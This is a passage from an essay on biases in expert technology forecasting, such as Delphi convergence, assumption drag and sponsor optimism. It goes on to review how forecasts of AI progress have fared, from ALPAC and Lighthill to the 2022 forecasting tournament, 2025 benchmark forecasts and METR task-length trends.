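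Asking outsiders the same questions is an easy way to find this bias. Tichy recommends panels that mix levels of expertise, types of knowledge and employers, and thinks large Delphi surveys have an advantage over small groups of specialists because they include such a mix.

Overconfidence needs a different remedy. *Overconfident Pessimism*, a forum post that draws on calibration research, recommends writing down predictions with probabilities and checking them later. Weather forecasters do well partly because they learn every week whether they were right. Technology forecasters may wait thirty years to find out, but training on questions that are answered sooner seems to reduce overconfidence on other subjects too. This training would not necessarily correct people's optimism about their own projects.

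### Who sits on the panel

The choice of panellists strongly affects what a panel notices. Each group on the *STAR 21* study covered one area of technology, and its optics panel expected computers that ran on light. The Academy's ozone panels relied on models of reactions between gases and missed reactions on the surface of cloud particles. The specialists on both studies knew their subjects well, but they also needed knowledge from other fields.

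Cuhls writes that the technologists who chose the topics for Japan's 1992 and 1997 surveys also decided what society would need. NISTEP changed this for the 2001 survey by adding three groups of experts from the social sciences and humanities, who considered new economic and social systems, ageing, and safety. The realisation rate for the 2001 survey was much the same as before, but that is a poor test of the change, since NISTEP added these experts to improve the choice of topics.

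Panels can also select survey respondents who resemble their own members. In the 2005 survey, panel members helped choose the topics and nominated the respondents. NISTEP asked them to look for more women and younger researchers, but 5% of the final respondents were women and 40% were in their fifties. Recruiting more people this way will reduce random error, but it will not correct any assumption that the panel members share with their colleagues.

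### What happens when a panel converges

A median can conceal disagreement. If 45 of 100 experts expect a breakthrough around 2030 and 55 expect it around 2060, the median is 2060, but if six of the 55 switch to the earlier date, it becomes 2030. In either case, a minister who sees only the median won't learn that nearly half the experts expect a very different date. Japan's median date for cloning just before Dolly may have hidden a similar minority. Publishing the whole distribution would fix most of this problem with little effort.

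Repeating the questions usually makes the answers more alike. In Japan's 2005 survey, the range containing the middle half of the dates for technical realisation shrank on average to 65% of its first-round width. If the first range had a 50% chance of containing the true date, the errors follow a bell curve, and the median does not change, the narrower range has only about a 34% chance. The narrowing is justified only if respondents learned something about the technology in the second round.

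Experts who revise their forecasts may have learned only what their colleagues thought. In the 2014 survey that Yokoo and Koshiba analysed, changes to the dates forecast for technical realisation went towards the most common answer more than twice as often as away from it. The design of the survey form also matters. NISTEP suggested that the ranges of answers had narrowed more in 2005 than in the previous survey partly because it had replaced some five-year answer options with ten-year ones.

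The news can change answers too. Between the two rounds of the 2005 survey, the importance scores of 56 topics rose by at least ten points out of a hundred. Fifteen of these topics were about infrastructure, and ten of those concerned earthquakes and other natural disasters. The first round ran in September and October 2004 and the second in December and January. A deadly earthquake struck Niigata in late October, and the Indian Ocean tsunami followed on 26 December. The danger from earthquakes in Japan was the same in January as in September. NISTEP doesn't give a reason for the rise, but these disasters are the most likely one.

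### Experiments on Delphi groups

Researchers have tested Delphi groups on questions with known answers. In 1968, Norman Dalkey ran ten experiments at RAND in which participants, mainly students, estimated facts of the kind found in an almanac. Face-to-face discussion tended to make a group's estimate less accurate, while anonymous rounds with feedback improved it more often than not.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi groups published by the late 1990s. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. These counts ignore the size of the differences, but they favour Delphi.

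Other experiments show that feedback can mislead. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant, who used a Delphi survey in 1971 to set goals for a school of education, falsely told respondents that an unpopular item had received a high rating. In the next round, the respondents rated it well above average. Fred Woudenberg concluded in a 1991 review that Delphi is very good at producing consensus, but does so largely through pressure to conform.

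Both sets of results make sense if accuracy depends on who changes their mind. The median improves when people who know little move towards people who know a lot. *An Analysis of the Reliability of Technology Forecasting Outcomes* (Yoon and Lee, 1998) found favourable conditions for this in a South Korean survey, where panellists with high expertise were more confident of their answers and those with low expertise converged more. Confident people often know the answer to an almanac question, but nobody knows the date of a breakthrough twenty years away, and if Tichy is right, the confident people are also the most optimistic. The experiments are therefore better evidence for using Delphi on questions of current fact than on long-range dates.

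However, the second rounds of Japan's surveys have tended to push forecast dates later. In the 2005 survey, the median dates for a general-purpose quantum computer and for efficient artificial photosynthesis both moved from 2024 to 2030. Feedback may therefore restrain the most hopeful respondents, even though it also silences the well-informed minority.

The best-supported way to improve forecasts is to show forecasters each other's reasons. In an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996, people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only a median, but their changes were more likely to improve accuracy. Sharing reasons is hardest in large national surveys, which have hundreds of questions and thousands of respondents.

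### Assumptions that outlive the facts

In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher compared decades of American forecasts about population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that their accuracy depended mainly on their core assumptions, the forecaster's view of the conditions in which a trend will develop. A better method could not make up for wrong assumptions, and when the assumptions were right, the choice of method was obvious or unimportant. More recent forecasts were generally more accurate, whatever the method, because their assumptions were more up to date.

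Ascher called the habit of keeping assumptions after evidence has contradicted them "assumption drag". Population forecasts are the classic case. American birth rates fell for decades before the Second World War, and demographers in the 1940s expected the decline to resume. Some projected that the population would level off at around 165 million late in the century. With the baby boom, the population passed that figure in the mid-1950s, and by 2000 it was 281 million.

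Electricity forecasting is an example from just after Ascher's book. American demand had grown by about 7% a year for decades, and in 1974 the power companies expected roughly that rate for the next ten years, although growth had already slowed sharply after the oil shock. They cut their ten-year forecast almost every year, but in the early 1980s they were still adjusting to the slowdown. The companies used new data in each revision but gave too much weight to the idea that the old rate would return.

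Assumption drag, the reliance on outdated assumptions, usually affects many forecasters at once. They read the same statistics and each other's reports, so agreement between several agencies may only mean that they all made the same assumption. Specialists may be more prone to it than most, because they formed their view of a field during training and have used it successfully since.

Ascher is hard to reconcile with the Tauri Group's finding that the forecasting method makes a significant difference. Part of the explanation may be that the choice of method affects which assumptions a forecast uses. A trend model uses the latest figures automatically, while a panel may rely on a ten-year-old picture of the field. However, the detailed model behind the Energy Information Administration's Reference case forecast renewables poorly when its assumption about tax credits was out of date.

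Ascher's results favour inexpensive forecasts that forecasters can redo often over large studies that take years. Forecasters can also list their core assumptions with the date of the evidence for each, so that readers can see which are out of date. Newer forecasts aren't always better, though, as the agency's projections of gas-fired electricity showed.

### Sponsors who want the project

A body that forecasts the success of something it hopes to build, sell or fund has a reason to be optimistic. The best numerical evidence comes from transport. Bent Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), reports that railways cost on average about 45% more than forecast and carried about half the expected passengers. If the forecasters had only lacked data, their errors would have fallen on both sides of zero and shrunk as methods improved, but the errors were on the optimistic side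 and did not shrink.

Flyvbjerg therefore prefers two other explanations. Planners may sincerely expect things to go well, or promoters may knowingly present attractive figures because their projects compete for money. Competition can favor underestimates even when few promoters are dishonest. If ten cities submit honest but uncertain estimates and the ministry funds the cheapest project, it will probably choose one whose estimate was too low.

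Institutional interest seems to have biased forecasts of nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted the industry, and in the early 1970s it expected about a thousand American reactors by 2000, when there were actually 104. But the commission's interest in nuclear power can't be the whole explanation, because power companies with no preference between coal and uranium also expected electricity demand to keep doubling every decade.

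Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, measures how far their results differed from their forecasts, and corrects the new forecast by the same amount. Britain's Department for Transport adopted such corrections in 2004. It told railway promoters to add 40% to their cost estimates if they would accept a 50% chance of overspending, and 57% if they would accept only a 20% chance. Forecasters can use the method without judging anyone's honesty, but they need comparable projects, and for a truly new technology the result may depend on which projects they choose.

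Sometimes a sponsor can make a forecast come true by funding the technology it predicts. Eto (1984), in *Statistical Analysis Methods of Delphi Consensus in Forecasting*, treats agreement among Japan's experts as a forerunner of national policy. In Eto's account, experts agree on what is promising, ministries and firms put money and staff into it, and success becomes more likely. The forecasts' hit rate would then partly measure the survey's influence.

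In *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda (2010) tested this account by asking scientists and engineers who had taken part in five Japanese foresight exercises between 1996 and 2007 how much the exercises affected policy. They thought the impact was not very high. Yoda points out that organisers have an incentive to tell outsiders that their work matters, whereas participants have less reason to. The second round of the sixth survey also could not have influenced the government's first basic plan for science, because it took place in December 1996 and the government had adopted the plan that July. Self-fulfilment therefore probably explains little of the record of these later surveys. It may have explained more in the 1970s, when ministries encouraged companies to invest in the fax machine.

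### The rewards for neutrality

Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) explains why the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) became so careful not to take sides. An expert who works for a president has one boss and gains by supporting that boss's policy. OTA had to satisfy both parties, both chambers and dozens of committees, so it would have lost more support than it gained by favoring one side. In its first years, critics suspected it of serving Senator Edward Kennedy. It survived by setting out options and leaving the choice to Congress.

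Bimber argues that politics can push experts towards neutrality when they advise a divided legislature, contrary to the common view that experts become more partisan as they get closer to politics. Neutral advice makes few enemies but also wins few passionate supporters, and in 1995 not enough members of Congress fought to keep the Office of Technology Assessment.

Neutrality discourages claims that can later be scored, though it doesn't make forecasts too high or too low. OTA did sometimes make such claims, as in a 1984 paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Carter judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence so remote that it should not guide national policy. When the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, OTA had outside experts review it and then stood by it. Four decades later, no country has such a defence. The case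 suggests that a neutral body can make a firm forecast if its procedure is strong enough to withstand complaints.

### Fear of alarming people

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err on the side of "least drama", although critics have often accused them of alarmism. Scientists value restraint, scepticism, dispassion and moderation, so they ask for stronger evidence before publishing a frightening result than a dull one.

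The effect is easy to calculate if the penalties for the two kinds of error are unequal. Let *a* be the cost of being too high by one unit and *b* the cost of being too low by one unit. The forecaster does best to report the number for which:

**Probability that the true value is lower = b ÷ (a + b)**

An expert who wants to minimise criticism will report their median estimate if they expect to be criticised equally for errors in either direction. A scientist who expects three times as much criticism for overstating sea-level rise as for understating it by the same amount will report a figure that they think has only a 25% chance of proving too high. They may do this without being dishonest or even aware of it.

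The evidence on sea level supports Brysse and colleagues reasonably well. Pieuvre, a science news outlet in Quebec, cites a 2008 comparison in which the sea had risen faster than two of three earlier reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had forecast. It also cites a 2009 synthesis of hundreds of climate studies, which found several subjects on which scientists had underestimated change and none on which they had overestimated it. But supporters of the argument chose these examples, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that over-predictions also occur, though less often. The Academy's 1979 estimate of ozone loss, the highest of its four, hardly erred towards least drama.

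A panel that must agree on every sentence has a further reason to understate risks. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, the least understood part of the danger, because scientists could not agree on how to model them. The text explained the omission, but many readers saw only the range, in which those changes counted as zero.

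Criticism of past warnings can make experts even more cautious. Arctic ozone is one of the cases that Brysse and colleagues discuss. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that winter. Warm weather prevented it, and critics called the warning a scare. In 2011, for the first time, Arctic ozone loss was comparable to that in the Antarctic hole.

Since then the IPCC has reported such a risk without claiming agreement. Its 2021 report gives a likely range for sea level rise and says separately that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 can't be ruled out if emissions are very high, so readers can plan for either the likely range or the higher figure.

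The same arithmetic can also lead officials to exaggerate a risk. If they expect to be blamed for failing to prepare for an epidemic but forgiven for an unnecessary vaccine, *b* is larger than *a*. President Ford's advisers on swine flu were probably in that position in 1976.

### Promises, and distance from the laboratory

Sociologists who study expectations explain why optimistic forecasts are hard to withdraw. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente describes how a promise turns into a requirement. Researchers say that a technology will solve an important problem, and a funder gives them money and time on that basis. Officials then put the promise into plans and targets, and the researchers have to deliver it. By then, publicly admitting doubt would endanger their own jobs and their colleagues' jobs.

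Promises about a technology can also constrain people who never made them. Van Lente and Arie Rip use Moore's law as an example. Chipmakers expected their rivals to keep up with the projected pace, so each had to aim for it too, and suppliers designed their equipment to arrive on schedule. The forecast helped to bring about its own fulfilment by coordinating the industry. When a technology disappoints because of physical limits or weak demand, the same process sustains its funding and keeps its predicted arrival a few years away.

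Van Lente's evidence consists of case studies, so it does not show how many years a promise typically adds to or takes off a forecast. The obvious safeguard is for people with no stake in the programme to judge its progress against milestones the funder wrote down at the start. It is less clear how well this works when everyone competent to judge depends on the same funder.

Donald MacKenzie found a related pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew how much judgement had gone into them and had some doubts. The missile's opponents, such as supporters of bombers, had strong doubts. The most certain people were those who were committed to the missile and used the figures but had not produced them. MacKenzie called this the "certainty trough", because a graph of uncertainty against distance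 from the work dips in the middle, where these people are.

NASA's managers fit MacKenzie's trough well, and so do officials who read only the overconfident summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*. But MacKenzie offered the trough as a sketch, and it does not always hold. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed climate modellers and other scientists in the 1990s. She found that some modellers were too attached to their models to see the models' faults, and that scientists close to the modelling who worked with observations could be more critical.

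The trough can be reconciled with Tichy's finding that the experts who knew most were the most optimistic, because MacKenzie's engineers were judging a device they had tested, while Tichy's experts were forecasting technology that mostly did not exist yet. An engineer can know the weaknesses of today's guidance system and still be sure that the next one will fix them. An assessor should therefore ask the makers how reliable the present system is, preferably in confidence and without their managers, and ask a wider group when the next one will arrive. The summary should include the makers' doubts, with numbers, because most users will read nothing else.

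### Which way each bias pushes

The table gives the usual direction of each bias. The entries for harm rest on less evidence than those for progress, because most of the surveys were about useful technologies.

| Bias | Forecasts of progress | Forecasts of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' optimism about their own field | Too much, too early | Too little from what they build, perhaps too much from a danger they study |
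| Panels from one discipline | Too much from its own methods, too little from others | Too little from causes outside it |
| Reliance on the median | Too little warning of early breakthroughs | Too little weight on a minority's warning |
| Outdated assumptions | Too little when a trend speeds up, too much when it slows | The same |
| Sponsors with a stake in success | Too much | Too little |
| Mandates that reward neutrality | Vague in both directions | Vague in both directions |
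| Fear of seeming alarmist | Too little, if the progress sounds dramatic | Too little |
| Promises made to win funds | Too much, too early | Too little from the promised technology |
| Users' distance from the work | Too much trust that it works | Too little |

Biases in forecasts of technical progress often oppose each other, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a panel's dates will be too early or too late. When panels assess harm, more of the biases lead them to underestimate it. A safety agency has three reasons to understate a danger if it takes its experts from manufacturers, publishes only what they all agree on and worries about seeming alarmist. An institute has reasons to overstate a danger if its budget depends on finding dangers or if it expects to be blamed for the next disaster. Opposing biases may not cancel out, because they may affect different claims. For example, a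 panel can predict that a technology will arrive ten years before it actually does and also underestimate the damage it will do.

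## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Official forecasts about AI date back to the 1960s, when a US committee considered whether computers would soon translate Russian. That committee and a later British reviewer were pessimistic, and they were right on their main point for decades. Since about 2020, forecasters have more often underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but many forecasts predicted its effects on roads and jobs too early.

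### Two early verdicts

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had supported machine translation for about ten years. They set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee to review it, and ALPAC (1966) found the results poor. In one test it cited, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics texts had 29% lower comprehension and read 21% more slowly than people who read human translations. Having people correct the machine's output cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33.

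ALPAC then forecast "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Its judgement of the existing systems has held up, and Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that their quality was poor and did not seem to justify the money. The forecast was accurate for general scientific text, which for decades no computer could translate reliably without an editor. But it was wrong about narrower uses. In 1976 a Montreal group delivered the METEO system to the Canadian government, and Kittredge (1981) reports that its translations of weather bulletins normally needed no revision.

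The committee also misjudged what people would find useful, which was sometimes a quick, rough translation rather than a good one months later. Slocum (1984) reports that US agencies kept using machine translation after 1966 because nothing else gave them information from Russian sources so quickly. Companies also sold systems based on the technology that ALPAC had condemned. ALPAC had considered only the US government's and American scientists' need to read Russian, and Hutchins faults it for overlooking commerce and industry.

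The report helped make its own forecast come true by ending most American funding for some twenty years. The loss of funding can't be the whole explanation, though, because researchers in Europe and Japan carried on and didn't produce good general machine translation in those years either.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for a similar review of AI as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he found some solid results in practical automation and in computer models of the brain, but he thought that general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the two, had failed. Even in chess, after 25 years of work, the best programs played only as well as a good club player, and their skill came from rules that people had written.

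Lighthill expected that over the next 25 years practical automation would move closer to engineering and brain modelling closer to psychology, until AI was no longer a single field. He also endorsed the view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. Both forecasts were largely accurate. By the late 1990s researchers in vision, speech and robotics had largely gone separate ways, and no general learning system existed. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it relied on fast search and hand-built rules, much as Lighthill had described.

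His weakest claim was an undated suggestion that software might never be able to simulate the brain's capacity to organise itself, whereas today's language models learn most of what they can do from data. He had declined to speculate about anything after 2000, so readers who took his report as a permanent verdict on AI were applying it well beyond the period it covered.

AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1972, some wrote to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence that knew as much as a person, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Tichy later found similar optimism in Delphi surveys among the people who knew a technology best.

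### Surveys of AI researchers

Modern researchers have been more cautious. In 2016 the research project AI Impacts asked people who publish on machine learning when AI would be able to do various narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) judged that the researchers had expected AI to be able to do nine of the tasks by then, and that it could do ten. The forecasts would have been less accurate if all the dates had been 1.5 times closer or 1.5 times further away, so they were not clearly too early or too late.

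The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would master. Their Brier score was 0.21, and answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. If Levermore scored all 32 tasks in the survey, someone who knew only that ten would be achieved, and gave every task the same probability, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers may therefore have known roughly how many tasks AI would master but very little about which ones. The scoring was also partly subjective, and revised judgements on two milestones had raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

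The forecasts in the next survey, in mid-2022, look worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that researchers expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. The review also describes two contests run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt in 2021 and 2022, in which skilled forecasters underestimated progress on difficult tests and AI experts underestimated it even more. The review concludes that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results of the 2016 survey.

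Researchers have also brought forward their forecasts for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That review leaves open whether researchers learned from recent progress or fell into an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. The habit could explain the 2023 date, which was 24 years away, but not the 2016 date, which was 45 years away.

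Neither date deserves much weight, because the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2016 survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, the researchers' combined forecast was 122 years. Anything that can do every task can do every occupation, so the forecasts for the two questions should have been close.

Official reports are even harder to score for accuracy. In 2023 the British government's science office published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI disrupts the workforce and one in which it falls short of expectations. The office presented them as plausible futures and gave no probabilities, so no outcome could show that the set was wrong, although in 2030 people will be able to say which scenario came closest.

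### The tournament of 2022

The best-documented test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had answers by September 2025.

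On AI, both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

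Better language models raised all the scores at once, so the four failures are not independent. The Olympiad result also involved some luck. Models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was far beyond any model. If another problem had been as hard as the sixth, AI would have missed gold, and the superforecasters would have looked right for at least another year.

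Checking forecasts early is also more likely to catch people who expected progress too late than people who expected it too soon. The institute could settle the question of when AI would win gold only because AI had won it. If AI hadn't won yet, the question would still be open, and nobody would have counted the people who expected gold too soon. The other three questions don't have this problem because they were about scores.

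The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Experts had expected 60 times as much and superforecasters 32 times as much.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules do well on rare events that don't happen and on things that change slowly, which many of the questions were about. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat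 extending the trend.

The institute had hoped to learn whose views on human extinction to trust, but people who did well on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction, from AI or from other dangers, than people who did badly. The test is weak, since 38 questions may not be enough to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and being good at predicting next year's test scores may not help much in forecasting the year 2100. But officials can't use these forecasting records as a reason to dismiss either the worried or the unworried experts. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

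### One year ahead

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. The AI Digest, a newsletter, surveyed 421 people around the start of the year. Most of them had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Measure for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
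|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
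| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some forecasts were easier than they look. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% while the survey was still open. Still, the forecasts of a group that expected very fast progress were about right on two of the five tests, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and slightly too high on the software repair test. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the others but were no more accurate.

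Two smaller records suggest what makes one-year forecasts succeed. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Brundage (2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22. He did best where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts. The investors who write the annual State of AI Report have graded 69 of their own predictions since 2018, marking 33 as correct and 13 as partly correct. They were better at predicting what AI companies would build than what governments and dealmakers would do.

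### A panel that keeps answering

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's successor to the tournament, a panel that puts new questions to 339 experts roughly every month. Most of the forecasts concern 2030 or 2040, so few can be scored yet, though an unexpected development already bears on one of them.

The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which people had solved only one since 2000. The median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040. For 2030, experts and superforecasters both put it at about 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem,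 one of the seven, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, "Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026).

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, gave a 40% probability for 2030, mainly because Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving such a problem. A rival company solved one first, about two months after that period ended. Most of the panel had either not seen the remark or discounted it, as is usually wise with executives' promises about their own products.

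Mayland also gave only 2% for 2027, and that forecast will probably count as excellent. The question requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognise the solution, which it will do only at least two years after publication, so the earliest possible date is September 2028. Recognition took seven years for the one problem solved before AI. If it takes that long again, the forecasts for 2030 will resolve as "no", and the people who thought AI least capable will get the best scores.

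The test used to score a forecast can also change before the forecast comes due. The panel's median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Epoch AI, which runs the test, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that the new version it released in June 2026 corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Anyone who scores the panel's forecast will have to choose a version.

### How far the panel has moved

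In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its first questions, which asks how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Three quarters of participants changed their answer by a point or less over nine months.

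The institute also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

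The panel had not answered this question before, so nobody can say exactly how far its date moved. The nearest earlier figure is from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The 2026 answers imply very roughly a 40% chance by 2047 (half of 80%). Part of this apparently large increase could come from differences in the definition and in who was asked.

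### Task length as a forecasting tool

Another question used the trend that many AI forecasters now rely on. METR, a group that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks. It then works out how long a task can be, in human time, before a model's success rate falls below a set level, such as 80%. If that length doubles at a steady pace, anyone can calculate when it will reach a target:

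**Months to target = doubling time in months × log₂(target length ÷ present length)**

When the spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. But the median expert didn't expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take at least 2.4 years. The superforecasters expected them in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

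Experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but it had not begun when they answered. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the forecast for December. By the end of 2026, models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. They may have succeeded less than 80% of the time, but the forecast that models would reach eight hours in 2030 now looks much too late.

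The trend has limits as a forecasting tool. METR measures performance on software tasks with a clear result, and Epoch AI points out that such tests are much tidier than real research, where people work on many things at once in millions of lines of code. To predict the date of some larger event, forecasters also have to decide what task length would bring it about. For example, the original model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was based on METR's trend and predicted when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. There are no past data on what task length that requires, so forecasters have to use their judgement even if the trend holds.

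### Forecasts that came too early

Driverless cars are the best-known case of excessive optimism. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, didn't open a service without safety drivers to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that driverless cars provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024.

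Brin was wrong by three years about when driverless cars would work in at least one place, a modest error for a technology forecast. Musk misjudged the scale, and the panel may be making the same mistake in its current forecasts. Its experts expect driverless cars to provide 7.3% of trips in 2027, which requires the share to triple every year from 2024. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, because companies have to deal with each city's rules in turn, and got 2.2%.

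Job losses have also come more slowly than forecast. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still short of radiologists well after 2021. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines could do, though many people read it as a forecast of unemployment. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs", December 2026). Fortune reported in December 2026 that companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023, about 0.1% of the American workforce ("Goldman crunches the layoff math"). Layoff counts miss cases where companies use AI instead of hiring people.

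People remember these forecasts because they failed, so these examples don't show how often such forecasts fail. Nobody seems to have scored a full set of predictions about driverless cars or jobs the way the institute scored its tournament.

Forecasters of AGI have erred in this direction too, at least by their own later judgement. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. During 2025, three researchers at the organisation behind it changed their AGI forecasts to later dates, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026). In 2026, two of them moved their dates earlier again.

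### Why forecasts of test scores were too slow

Technology surveys have usually overestimated the pace of progress, so it is odd that forecasts of AI test scores underestimated it. One possible reason is that a test measures capability alone, while the developments covered by surveys often require people to buy and use something. In the tournament, the same people underestimated progress on AI scores and overestimated it on carbon capture. This gives the explanation some support and shows that the difference wasn't due to the forecasters' temperament.

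But adoption doesn't always lag behind forecasts. Forecasters who had predicted most 2025 test scores quite well underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, when many of them had assumed it would double or triple. ALPAC had also underestimated the use of machine translation, which people adopted long before it was good. Japan's reviewers blamed technical difficulty for more failed topics than any other cause. Carbon capture and driverless cars, unlike chatbots, need factories, vehicles and permits, so the gap between physical and information technologies seen in the military forecasts may explain more than the gap between capability and adoption.

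Accuracy also depends on which tests people forecast. Researchers design new tests that current models fail, and scores near zero give forecasters no trend to extrapolate. Scores on ARC-AGI, a well-known set of puzzles, rose only from 0% to 5% between 2020 and 2024, and many people expected real progress to take years, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts. OpenAI's o3 passed 75% in December 2024. Scores on such tests tend to follow an S-curve, so forecasters who draw a straight line through the early results will guess too low. Some forecasters learn this and overcorrect, as when several people in the 2025 survey argued that SWE-bench scores had reached the steep part of the curve, and the median forecast for that test was too high.

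The best-supported finding is that forecasters disregarded trends they could have looked up. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares how fast participants in the 2022 tournament and Epoch AI assumed spending on the largest AI training runs would grow. Superforecasters assumed 6% to 11% a year, experts 6% to 20%, and Epoch AI 34% to 91%. Over eight years, growth of 10% a year roughly doubles spending, and growth of 34% multiplies it by ten. Some teams argued that the fast growth could not last many more years, much as energy forecasters had argued about solar power.

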